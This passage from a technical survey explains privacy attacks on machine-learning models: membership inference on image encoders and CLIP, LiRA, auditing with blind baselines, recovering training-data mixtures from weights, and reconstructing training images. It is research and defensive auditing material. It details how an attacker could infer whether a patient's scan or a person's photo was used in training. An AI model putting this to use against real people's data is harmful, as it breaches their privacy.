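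| Signal | What the tester does | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of repeated answers | Asks the same question about a picture several times and compares the answers | The picture allows only one sensible answer |
| Sensitivity to image corruption | Blurs the picture or adds noise, then measures how much the output changes | Large, simple shapes survive blurring |
| Semantic distraction | Adds content that points away from the subject and checks whether the answer changes | The subject is too obvious to miss |
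| Cross-modal alignment | Measures how closely the model links the picture with its text | The text is a literal description of the picture |

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question about a picture is similar to EncoderMI, except that the variation comes from the model's random choice of words. Five answers make ten pairs, and a text encoder can measure how similar the answers in each pair are. The tester only needs the answers, so this can work through an ordinary chat service. It fails if the service always gives the same answer to the same question, because every picture then gets the maximum similarity score.

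An image-corruption test compares a model's embeddings of the clean and damaged versions of a picture, or its answers about them if the tester doesn't have the weights. The tester should use known members to find out whether a larger difference suggests that the picture was in the training set or that it wasn't. The difference might be small for a memorized picture because the model still recognizes it, or large because the damage removes fine details the model had memorized.

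Semantic distraction changes the meaning of the input but not the quality of the picture. For example, a tester could show a photograph of a birthday party and mention a funeral in the question. If the model still describes the party in the same words, it may have memorized the description. But models differ in how readily they follow a misleading question, so the tester should compare pictures within one model and use the same kind of distraction for each.

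Testing by cross-modal alignment requires the text that accompanied the picture in training, or a good guess at it, so it suits a photographer who wrote the original caption better than a stranger who has only the image. A caption with an unusual detail provides a better test than one such as "a red bus", which will match a picture of a red bus whether or not the model was trained on that pair.

These alternative explanations are all forms of dataset-level correlation. Planting a detail that a model could not infer from the picture, such as a person's favourite number, avoids much of this problem. In one such experiment, the AUC rose to about 0.70 after 100 passes through the training data (epochs). This is clear evidence that the model retained a trace of the planted details, but it is too weak to determine reliably whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

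The number of epochs also matters. Developers often fine-tune large models for only a few epochs, so training for 100 repeats each record unusually often. The result is more relevant to a hospital that trains for a long time on a small set of records than to a developer who uses each web image once.

### The methods compared

The table separates models that researchers trained for their experiments from models released by others. Guessing is 50% accurate in these trials. The figures for identity inference are true-positive rates, so they cannot be compared directly with the accuracies.

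| Method | Access needed | Shadow model | Data tested | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncoderMI, Liu and colleagues | Embeddings of altered copies | Yes | Tiny-ImageNet, models trained for the experiment | 89–97% accuracy |
| Embedding length, *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* | Embeddings and some known members | No | Small pictures, MoCo models trained for the experiment | 50% to 98% accuracy, depending on the MoCo version |
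| Embedding length, *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* | Embeddings and some known members | No | ImageNet, MoCo models released by others | Up to 78% accuracy |
| Restoring hidden patches, Li and colleagues | Encoder weights | Yes | Small pictures, models trained for the experiment | 68–89% accuracy |
| PartCrop, Zhu and colleagues | Embeddings for each location and some known members | Only if no members are known | Small pictures, models trained for the experiment | 74–79% accuracy on MoCo, 56–66% on MAE and DINO |
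| PartCrop, Zhu and colleagues | Embeddings for each location and some known members | No | ImageNet, published weights where available | 66% accuracy on MoCo |
| Identity inference, Hintersdorf and colleagues | Match scores, photographs and candidate names | No | 200 celebrities, models trained for the experiment | Above 95% of members found with 75 training pictures each, about 25% with one |
| Identity inference, Hintersdorf and colleagues | Match scores, photographs and candidate names | No | 152 celebrities, OpenCLIP models released by others | Above 69% of members found, with only eight non-members tested |
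| UMID, Cheng and colleagues | Weights of both encoders and a name | No | 200 celebrities, models trained for the experiment | 90–95% accuracy on ResNets, 68–69% on a vision transformer |

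## Checking a membership test when the training set is unknown

Checking a membership test requires one group of records from the training set and another from outside it. If the developer keeps the training set secret, the tester has to guess which records belong in which group. Any other difference between the groups can then be mistaken for a sign of membership.

### The trial on OpenAI's CLIP

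Liu and colleagues applied EncoderMI to the CLIP image encoder that OpenAI had released. The method classifies a picture as a training member when altered copies of it have unusually similar embeddings. OpenAI collected CLIP's training pairs using 500,000 popular keywords but did not publish the pairs, so Liu and colleagues searched Google Images for 100 everyday words, such as "clock", "house" and "bus", and kept ten pictures for each. They treated these 1,000 pictures and another 1,000 from Flickr as potential members, but acknowledge that some may not have been in CLIP's training set.

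Liu and colleagues also needed pictures that were certainly not in CLIP's training set. For each website, they downloaded another 2,000 pictures, paired them at random and joined each pair into a single image. CLIP could hardly have trained on these combinations, which did not exist before. The attack was right for 66% to 75% of the pictures, and the researchers concluded that CLIP had overfitted its training data.

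A simpler explanation may be that the attack detects which pictures were joined. Suppose a joined picture shows a clock on the left and a bus on the right, and five of EncoderMI's ten random crops land on each side. Then 25 of the 45 pairs of crops contain one crop of the clock and one of the bus, and the embeddings in those pairs will differ whether or not CLIP trained on either photograph. An ordinary picture of a clock produces no such pairs, so the attack could do much better than guessing even on an encoder that had memorized nothing.

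A tester could check this by running the attack on ordinary and joined pictures that are all newer than CLIP. If the attack still labels the ordinary ones as members, it is detecting the joins.

The attack also flagged more of the potential members from Google (87% to 91%) than from Flickr (76% to 82%). More of the Google pictures may have been in the training set, or Google's results may show one object more clearly, so that crops of the same picture look alike.

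### How the two groups can differ

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between two groups of records. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found such shifts in eight published collections for testing membership attacks on large models.

Some differences between members and non-members come from dates. In a collection called WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards, so a test could separate them by date rather than by whether the model was trained on them. Photographs have the same problem, since newer ones show newer phones and cars.

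LAION-MI contains image-text pairs for testing models trained on the LAION web data. Its non-members come from a multilingual part of LAION, with captions translated into English. Members and non-members had to meet the same image-quality threshold, and pairs were then selected so that the two groups' captions were hard to tell apart on average.

Small differences in style remained. Non-breaking spaces appeared in 0.3% of the members' captions and in none of the non-members', because the translation program never produced them. So few captions contain the character that it barely affects average accuracy. But it is enough for an attack judged at a low false-positive rate, which only has to identify a few members with confidence.

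### Blind baselines

Das and colleagues detected these shifts with blind baselines, which guess membership from the records alone and never query the model. A tester can build one in four steps:

1. Put 80% of the members and non-members in a training group and the rest in a test group.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell members from non-members in the training group, for example by the words in their captions.
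3. Measure its success on the test group.
4. Compare the result with the attack's, using the same metric.

If the member and non-member groups differ only in membership, a classifier that cannot query the model should do no better than guessing. In the table, a blind baseline of this kind beats the best published attack on each collection, even though the attacks could query a trained model.

| Collection | False-positive rate | Members found by best attack | Members found by blind baseline |
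|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| LAION-MI | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers from two adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

These results show that the trials don't distinguish a trace of the training data in the model from a difference between the groups, so the attacks may still have found such a trace. In the CLIP trial, a blind classifier could separate the groups just by detecting the line where two pictures meet.

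The baseline for LAION-MI used only captions. For an encoder trained on pictures alone, a tester could embed the pictures with an unrelated encoder and train the blind classifier on those embeddings. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* for iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs whose official test split comes from the same camera locations as the training split. Their classifiers distinguished the two splits with an AUC of up to 0.847, so using an official test split doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a blind classifier fails, that is some evidence that the comparison is fair, but a better classifier might still find a difference.

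Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers chose the training data at random. The DataComp project trained CLIP-type models on pools of image-text pairs drawn at random from a larger web collection. The largest of these pools contains 1.28 billion pairs. Pairs outside a pool can serve as non-members for models trained on it. If the developers filtered the pool before training, the tester must apply the same filter to the non-members.

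### Why a flag is not proof

A photographer might want to show a court that a company trained an encoder on a particular picture. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that a membership test can't provide this proof because nobody can establish its false-positive rate. For a picture x, the relevant rate is

FPR = Pr[ the test flags x | the developer trained the model without x ].

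The probability is taken over the randomness of training. To estimate it, the photographer would have to train the company's model many times without the picture. That would be far too expensive, and the photographer doesn't know the rest of the training set or the exact training procedure.

Testers often count how many other non-members the test flags, but this doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly flag x itself. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that has a low loss on x in half of all training runs, even without training on it, and a high loss on every other non-member. A test that flags low losses would wrongly flag x half the time, but its false-positive rate on the other non-members would be zero.

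Another problem is that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. If a photographer took ten frames of one scene and the company trained on one, a test might flag all ten. Nine of those results would be wrong, even if the model had memorized the scene.

This objection applies to outsiders who want to prove that a production model was trained on a particular record. A developer can leave records out at random and measure how often the test wrongly flags them, and Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests for that purpose. A test that falls short of proof can still cause harm, since an insurer could turn down an applicant based on a result that wouldn't convince a judge.

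### Marker records, held-out data and whole collections

Zhang and colleagues propose a sound alternative for owners who plan ahead. The owner creates a set of possible marker records, also called canaries, and publishes one chosen at random. After the model's release, the owner ranks all of the possible markers by how familiar they seem to the model. If the owner claims a match only when the published marker is among the top k, then

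FPR ≤ k / (number of possible markers).

This holds because at most k markers can be in the top k for any model. If the model never trained on the published marker, that marker is no more likely than any other to be among them. The probability comes from the owner's random choice of marker, so calculating it doesn't require retraining the model.

Zhang and colleagues give examples from text, but the same reasoning would apply to a CLIP-type model. A photographer could write 1,000 versions of a caption, each with a different random number, and publish the picture with one of them. If the released model ranks that caption among the ten best matches for the picture, the photographer can claim that the model was trained on the pair, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

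The published marker must not influence anything else in the training set, so it should be something only a web crawler is likely to read. A negative result means little, because the developer may have shortened the caption or the text encoder may ignore long numbers. The method also doesn't work for pictures already published without a marker.

Another possible reply to the objection is to compare the disputed records with held-out data from the same source. A news agency could compare photographs published just before the model's training cutoff with those published just after. The two groups would be similar, but neither would be in the training set if the developer last copied the agency's website a year before the cutoff. The stated cutoff may also be wrong.

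An owner could instead use unpublished versions of the same work. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version usually differs from its drafts, and that publishing a work affects other data. In their example, a model trained without the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the text with the name "Harry Potter" than with a substitute, because so many other pages discuss the books. Screenshots and parodies could likewise expose a model to a famous photograph even if the developer had removed the original.

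Tests on whole collections, known as dataset inference, combine weak evidence from many records. This averages out random errors but does not remove a distribution shift. Suppose an agency's published photographs score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than its unpublished ones because editors chose the clearest pictures. With 100 photographs in each group, the gap is only 0.7 standard errors, too small to count as evidence. With 10,000 in each group, it is about seven standard errors and looks conclusive, even if the model trained on none of them.

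### Setting a separate standard for each record

Most simple tests apply one threshold to every picture, although some pictures get a high score from any good model. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) flagged the pictures on which a classifier had the lowest loss as members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members.

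Their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, uses shadow models to work out what score to expect for each record:

1. Train many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that each record is in the training sets of half the models.
2. For the record in question, collect one set of scores from the models trained with it and another from those trained without it. For a classifier, the score is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the confidence in the correct label.
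3. Fit a bell curve to each set of scores.
4. Find the target model's score s for the record, and calculate the ratio

Λ = (height of the "with" curve at s) / (height of the "without" curve at s).

5. Flag the record if Λ is above a threshold.

The table uses invented averages for two pictures. Every curve has a standard deviation of 1, and the target model's score is 3 for both pictures.

| Picture | Average score without the picture | Average score with it | Λ |
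|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary dog | 4.0 | 4.5 | About 0.5 |
| Black swan | −1.0 | 3.0 | About 3,000 |

A score of 3 is slightly low for the dog picture, even for a model that did not train on it. The same score is very hard to explain for the black swan picture unless that picture was in the training set.

On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members, while the single loss threshold identified none. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the primary benchmark for newer attacks. A version of LiRA that needs less compute uses only shadow models trained without the record, so the tester can train them before knowing which records to check. Its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than that of full LiRA at the same false-positive rate.

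To run LiRA on an encoder, a tester would have to use another score, such as the similarity between crops. The main obstacle is the computation needed to train shadow models. Carlini and colleagues trained 64 for ImageNet and 256 for each smaller dataset. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained a model on 40 million pairs. At the speed of that run, training 64 CLIP-type shadow models would take 640 days on 32 graphics processors, and OpenAI trained CLIP on ten times as many pairs. LiRA is much more feasible for a hospital with 20,000 scans.

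### Strong attacks on large models

The best evidence of what LiRA can do at a larger scale comes from language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, ranging from 10 million to one billion parameters, on up to 100 million web texts. They used 128 reference models for most experiments because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

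After one pass through the recommended amount of data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. Repeating the data clearly raised the AUC, which went from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes for one model. For another model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through all its texts and 0.744 after two passes through half of them.

The AUC could therefore be higher than 0.7 for image encoders, since some of them go through their training data hundreds of times. An encoder that trains on each web picture only once is more like the language models that resisted the attack.

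For many texts in the training set, the chance that LiRA would flag them as members was close to 50%, so the order of the training data could change the result.

A successful membership test also didn't mean an attacker could recover the text. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of these with meaningful probability, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

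### How often a flag is right

If π is the share of candidates that are members, the share of flags that are right is

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

Suppose a test has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 1% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, and someone runs it on 100,000 candidates.

| Share of members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
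| One in two | 500 of 50,000 | 50 of 50,000 | 91% |
| One in 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 99 of 99,000 | 9% |

The test is equally good in both rows. Researchers usually report results for equal numbers of members and non-members, but the situation of an insurer that screens all its applicants is closer to the second row. The 713 correct flags out of 1,000 also came from a collection in which half the texts were members. If only one in 100 texts had been a member, about 2% of flags at the same threshold would have been correct.

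Small errors in the false-positive rate also affect precision. If the true rate is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, precision falls from 91% to 77% in the first row and from 9% to 3% in the second.

Earlier trials of LiRA often set its threshold using the target model's own members and non-members, which a real attacker doesn't have. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues set the threshold using shadow models instead, and the false-positive rate missed its intended value. When members made up at most 10% of candidates, precision often fell well below the near-perfect levels of earlier trials.

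Standard methods for limiting overfitting weakened the attack further. The list of records flagged at a very low false-positive rate also changed considerably between training runs, although the overall ranking of records was more stable. A developer who removes only the records flagged in one run may therefore miss others that are just as exposed.

### Audits that need no retraining

Two recent methods audit a finished model without shadow models. Like the one-model déjà vu test, they estimate how much someone could guess without the model. They then convert the attack's advantage over that baseline into a measure of privacy loss.

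Under differential privacy with δ = 0, no membership test can have a true-positive rate above e^ε times its false-positive rate. A test that finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% therefore implies that the privacy loss ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3, ignoring sampling error. A better attack might show that ε is larger.

Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024), in *PANORAMIA*, designed their audit for someone who knows some of the training records but has no suitable non-members:

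1. Train an image generator on some of the known members.
2. Use it to create artificial non-members.
3. Train an attack to tell other known members from the artificial records, using both the record and the target model's loss on it.
4. Train a blind baseline on the same task without the target model.
5. Subtract the baseline's result from the attack's.

The subtraction assumes that the generator produces realistic images often enough. In formal terms, for some constant c and every possible record x,

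P_generator(x) ≥ e^(−c) × P_real(x).

A smaller c means a better generator. The baseline gives a lower bound on c, and the attack gives a lower bound on c + ε. For one overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier, these bounds were 2.44 and 3.60, so PANORAMIA's estimate of the privacy loss ε was the difference, 1.16. An audit with real non-members gave 1.22.

The reported difference is not a lower bound on ε, as Kazmi and colleagues acknowledge. If the true value of c were 3.00, the attack would only show that ε is at least 0.60. A baseline that recognizes artificial images poorly therefore makes the model appear to leak more than the evidence supports.

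When Cebere and colleagues tried to reuse PANORAMIA's image generator, classifiers using an independent encoder's embeddings distinguished real images from generated ones with an AUC between about 0.92 and 0.98, so they had to build a different generator for their own audit.

Zero-Run auditing starts from known members and known non-members. The non-members may be artificial or come from another source. A blind classifier estimates each record's propensity score, the probability that it is a member given its contents alone. The audit then randomly discards some of the attack's guesses, keeping a larger share for records whose contents reveal little about membership. In the version used for the paper's main results, the chance of keeping a guess is the smaller of q/(1 − q) and (1 − q)/q, where q is the propensity score.

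| Propensity score | Chance of keeping the guess |
|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 25% |
| 0.99 | About 1% |

If the attack still guesses better than a given privacy level allows, the audit rejects that level. This gives a lower bound on μ, another measure of privacy loss. μ is the distance between the centres of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and telling members from non-members is at least as hard as telling which curve a single value was drawn from. At μ = 0.6, an attacker could catch at most about 4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

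Cebere and colleagues found a lower bound on μ of between 0.58 and 0.62 for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch, depending on how they estimated the propensity scores. The bound was between 0.03 and 0.08 when they trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained network. For a language model, ignoring the distribution shift would have raised the reported figure from about 0.7 to 1.86.

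The bound is valid only if the auditor knows for certain which records are members, the sampled records are independent, and the propensity scores do not understate the shift. Nobody can confirm the last condition, so Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the propensity model for others to challenge. Their adjustment for errors in the scores is only approximately valid.

The two groups must also overlap. When Cebere and colleagues compared emails from two different collections, the classifiers separated them almost perfectly and the corrected bound fell to zero. Because the audit could not measure any leakage in that case, the zero does not mean that the model was safe.

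Neither paper tested a self-supervised encoder. An assessor who adapts these methods would need a suitable attack score, such as crop similarity, and would have to estimate the propensity scores with a different encoder, because using the target's own embeddings could make real leakage look like distribution shift. The result would also describe the model's training as a whole, so it could not show whether one person's photograph was in the training set.

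### Checklist for a reported result

1. **How does the tester know which records are members?** A published list of training files is good evidence. A keyword search or a date is a guess.
2. **Where did the non-members come from?** The best ones are records that the developer left out at random before training. If they came from elsewhere, look for differences in date, source, file format and editing.
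3. **How well does a blind baseline do?** It should use the same records and the same metric as the attack.
4. **Are there near-duplicates across the groups?** Consecutive frames or repeat scans of one patient can make non-members look like members and hide leakage.
5. **Are there enough non-members?** With 1,000 of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a single record, so one more mistake would double it.
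6. **How did the tester choose the threshold?** A threshold tuned on the target model's known members may not be available to a real attacker.
7. **What share of the candidates were members?** Recalculate the precision for the share an attacker would face.
8. **Does the test flag the same records after retraining?** If not, the result may describe the model's overall leakage but not the risk to a particular person.
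9. **What does a reported privacy bound mean?** Check whether it is a true lower bound, which assumptions it needs, and how much the two groups overlapped.

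## What weights reveal about the training set as a whole

A membership test deals with one record at a time, but published weights can also reveal facts about the whole training set, such as the kinds of records it contained and their proportions. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and the training records determine the direction of each step. The difference between the weights before and after training is therefore a rough summary of the data.

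### Finding substitute data

Developers often fine-tune a public model on private data and publish the result, so an outsider can download both versions. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used such pairs of language models to search public text for a substitute for the private data. Their method, SELECT, assumes the outsider also knows the main training settings, including the optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into weight changes).

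For each candidate document x, the outsider calculates u(x), the change in the weights that one training step on x would cause. The document's score is

score(x) = u(x) · (θ_final − θ_base),

where θ_final and θ_base are the two sets of weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 4). A document that would change them by (0.3, 0.4) scores 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 because it pushes in the same direction. One that would change them by (0.4, −0.3) scores 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

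The full method for a text classifier has five steps:

1. Collect public documents, such as 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and label them with the fine-tuned model.
2. Blend the two sets of weights in different proportions to imitate the stages of training.
3. For each document, calculate the weight change at each stage, using only the model's last layer to save computation.
4. Select 1,000 documents one at a time, so that their combined effect points towards the fine-tuned weights.
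5. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the selection.

Choosing documents one at a time matters. When Morris and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring documents all at once, accuracy on a news classification task was 48%, compared with 66% for a random selection. They suspect the top documents were too similar to each other.

| Task | Random documents | SELECT | Original training data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
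| News topics (AG News) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The method also worked for a language model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned on web documents. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, was 3.31 with random documents, 2.30 with SELECT, and 2.01 with the original data.

These results show that the selected documents teach a model skills similar to those it would learn from the private documents, but the two sets need not resemble each other. On the news task, a measure of the distance between the selection and the true data fell only from 1.11 to 1.07. When Morris and colleagues replaced a selection entirely with real training records, the distance fell to 0.685. A selection that works well as a substitute also doesn't identify the source of the private data. In another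 experiment on the news task, Wikipedia passages gave 79% accuracy and documents from the true source gave 82%.

Morris and colleagues also mixed some of the real training records into the public documents. As these records grew from about 10% to 90% of the candidates, the selection became more useful and closer to the real training data. The researchers conclude that an outsider may be able to locate leaked training data this way. But a random selection would also contain more real records as their share grew, so a stronger test would compare the share of real records in the selection with their share among the candidates.

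SELECT needs the weights from which training started. These are public when a hospital fine-tunes a public image encoder on its own scans, but usually not when a developer trains an encoder from random initial weights. Morris and colleagues tested SELECT only on language models. With a self-supervised encoder, an outsider would probably also have to replace the missing projector to calculate the training loss.

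### Estimating the mix of sources

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model pair to estimate how much each source contributed to the fine-tuning data. The outsider needs a list of possible sources and some labelled records from each.

The method blends the two sets of weights at 15 points. At each point, it calculates how strongly a training step on each sample record would push the blended model towards the fine-tuned one, then averages these scores by source. Records from a heavily used source should push harder in that direction. A fixed formula can estimate each source's share from these averages, but a small network trained on models with known mixtures usually does this better.

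Huang and colleagues tested this on BERT, a text encoder, and GPT-2 Small, a language model. For each of four text collections, they fine-tuned both models on 40 known mixtures of 5,000 examples each. The sources in a mixture were categories within the collection, such as four news topics. The best version's mean error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares.

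The invented example below shows what errors of about this size mean for a model fine-tuned on notes from four hospital departments.

| Department | True share | Estimate with BERT-sized error | Estimate with GPT-2-sized error | Equal guess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency | 60% | 51% | 39% | 25% |
| Cardiology | 20% | 23% | 27% | 25% |
| Maternity | 15% | 18% | 22% | 25% |
| HIV clinic | 5% | 8% | 12% | 25% |
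| Mean error, percentage points | | 4.5 | 10.5 | 17.5 |

Both estimates put the departments in the right order, but neither is good evidence that the HIV clinic contributed anything. An error of three or seven points could turn a true share of zero into a small positive one. The formula in WARP's last step also gives every listed source a share above zero, and WARP can't detect a source that the outsider left off the list.

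The averages cover collections with three to ten categories. For the four-category collection, the error was about 0.03 for BERT and between 0.115 and 0.130 for GPT-2 Small. Real sources may be harder to separate than news topics, since notes from two similar clinics could change the weights in nearly the same direction.

A simpler method came fairly close to WARP's accuracy. It flags sample records whose loss fell sharply during fine-tuning, then counts the flags for each source. Its average error was 0.063 for BERT and 0.141 for GPT-2 Small, and for each model it beat WARP on two of the four collections. However, Huang and colleagues chose its threshold to maximize detection accuracy, which an outsider couldn't do without records known to be in the training set.

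Withholding the intermediate versions of a model doesn't seem to limit what its weights reveal about the training set. With BERT, the small network's average error was 0.074 using real versions saved during training and 0.047 using simple blends of the first and last versions. Huang and colleagues think the blends worked better because real training follows a noisier path.

### Categories, size and other clues

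*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) introduces ProbeX, a network that takes an image model's weights as input and predicts which categories of images that model was trained on. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) continues this work with models including DINO and masked autoencoders, each fine-tuned on 50 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100. To do the same with a hospital's encoder, an outsider would need many example models with known training categories, preferably fine-tuned from the same base model.

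Weights can also reveal the number of training records. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates how many images a developer used to fine-tune an image generator with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. An insurer could use such an estimate to decide whether a membership attack is worth trying, since models trained on small datasets often leak more.

A generative model's outputs can also reveal properties of its training set. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that collects a fine-tuned language model's answers to chosen prompts and counts how many show a certain trait. If 30% of the patients in the generated reports are women, the attacker estimates that about 30% of those in the training reports were too. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the base and fine-tuned models' scores for each possible next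 word, then ranks the words by how much fine-tuning changed their scores. For a model that writes medical reports, the list might include drugs that only one kind of clinic prescribes.

Some clues about training data don't require a base model. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the embeddings of an open-weights language model and concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that the size of a word fragment's embedding depends on many factors and called for controlled experiments. Such clues can suggest what to investigate, but they don't establish what data the developer used.

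### Reconstructing images from a classifier

Under some conditions, an attacker can recover actual training images from the weights. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did this with small classifiers that sorted pictures into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. They relied on a theoretical result that long training pushes the weights of certain networks towards a solution of

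θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ).

Here θ is the list of weights, xᵢ is a training image, and yᵢ is its class, written as 1 or −1. Φ is the classifier's output, and ∇Φ measures how a small change to each weight would affect that output. λᵢ measures how much the image contributes to the final weights. Because λᵢ is zero for all images except those closest to the boundary between the classes, the attack can recover only those images.

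The attacker knows θ and has to find the images. They start with candidate images of random noise, at least twice as many as they think the training set contained. They then adjust the candidates and their λ values to bring the two sides of the equation as close as possible, with penalties for negative λ values and impossible pixel values.

Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of recognizable but slightly noisy pictures from classifiers trained on 500 tiny images. The conditions favoured recovery, since the classifiers went through their data a million times. Recovery became harder as the training set grew.

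*Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) applies the attack to a more common situation, where small classifiers are trained on embeddings from published encoders, including DINO and CLIP, that are kept fixed. This version of the attack first recovers the embeddings of the classifier's training images. For each recovered embedding, it then searches for an image whose embedding points in the same direction.

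Turning one embedding into an image took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and the first stage produced at least 25,000 candidate embeddings, so converting them all would take about 520 days. Oz and colleagues noticed that good candidates tend to form clusters, so they converted only the averages of the 45 largest clusters, which would take about a day. An attacker can choose these clusters without the original images.

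Most of the reconstructed pictures came from classifiers trained on 100 images, and many clearly resembled the originals. The attack still recovered some embeddings from training sets of up to 2,000 images. DINO embeddings gave some of the best pictures, while DINOv2 embeddings were harder to turn into pictures. For CLIP, Oz and colleagues used an image generator and took the correct length of each embedding from the training data. An outsider wouldn't have that data.

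The number of unknowns helps explain these limits. Each training image adds 769 unknowns, 768 for its embedding and one for λ. The main classifier had about 385,000 weights, which is five times the number of unknowns for 100 images but roughly equal to the number for 500. A two-class linear classifier has only 768 weights, not counting a constant, which may be why the attack works poorly on linear classifiers.

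The attack can expose images used to train the classifier, but not those used to train the encoder. If a hospital publishes a small classifier trained on DINO embeddings of 100 patients' scans, those scans are at risk but DINO's own training images are not, even though DINO's public weights make the attack's second stage possible. Oz and colleagues did not test models in which the developer had also fine-tuned the encoder.

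A reconstructed image may also match no real training image. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that many different training sets can satisfy Haim and colleagues' equation. For example, an attacker can replace one image with two altered versions whose contributions add up to the original's. If the training data don't vary in every possible direction, infinitely many false sets exist, and some are very far from the true one.

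An attacker who already knows something about the data can rule out many false training sets. In experiments on CIFAR images, the attack worked less well as the attacker knew the range of possible pixel values less precisely. But attackers usually know the range for images, and they can learn the range for embeddings by running public pictures through the encoder.

Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training makes a network harder to attack. Haim and colleagues and Oz and colleagues, however, found that longer training improved reconstruction. Refael and colleagues' theory concerns attackers with no prior knowledge, so a developer shouldn't rely on long training for protection.

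Reconstructing an entire web-scale training set looks far out of reach. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, studied a simplified network and found that full recovery becomes possible when

number of parameters ≫ numbers per image × number of images.

In a test with 100 tiny images of 3,072 numbers each, recovery became possible at around 307,000 parameters, about one for each number in the images, and the whole set was recovered at ten times as many. The largest DINOv3 encoder has 6.7 billion parameters, but its 1,689 million training images, as colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, contain about 250 trillion numbers, roughly 38,000 times as many. This comparison is only a rough guide for such a different model, and it concerns the training set as a whole. An encoder far below the threshold can still memorize individual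 pictures, as the déjà vu tests show.

### When facts about the whole set harm people

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, because general facts about a training set rarely reveal anything about a particular person. It makes an exception for data from one or a few people, such as the health readings on someone's phone. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points out that general facts may still reveal sensitive information about the place the data came from.

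For most web-trained encoders, the risk to individuals seems small. Nobody is harmed if an outsider learns that 3% of the training pictures show food. The risk is greater when everyone in a source shares a sensitive trait. Suppose a hospital trains an encoder on scans from its HIV clinic but describes them only as "chest scans from our patients". A membership test could show that a person's scan was in the training set, but it would reveal their diagnosis only if the weights also revealed that the scans came from the clinic.

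Knowing the source can also make a weak membership test more useful by narrowing the list of candidates. The test in the earlier example had a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one in 100 applicants is a member, about 9% of the applicants it flags are members. If the insurer learns which clinic supplied the data and tests only applicants who live nearby, one in five might be a member, and about 71% of those flagged would be members. *ImpMIA* (2025) links the two kinds of attack more directly, using Haim and colleagues' equations to pick likely members from a list of candidates.

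A hospital can check whether a model's weights would reveal that a small source, such as one clinic, contributed training data. It could fine-tune several models with the clinic's scans and several with the same number of scans from other departments, then use an adapted version of WARP to estimate the clinic's share of each model's training data. If the estimates are consistently higher for the models that used the clinic's scans, an outsider with similar sample records might also be able to detect the clinic's involvement.

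## Testing encoders trained on patient data

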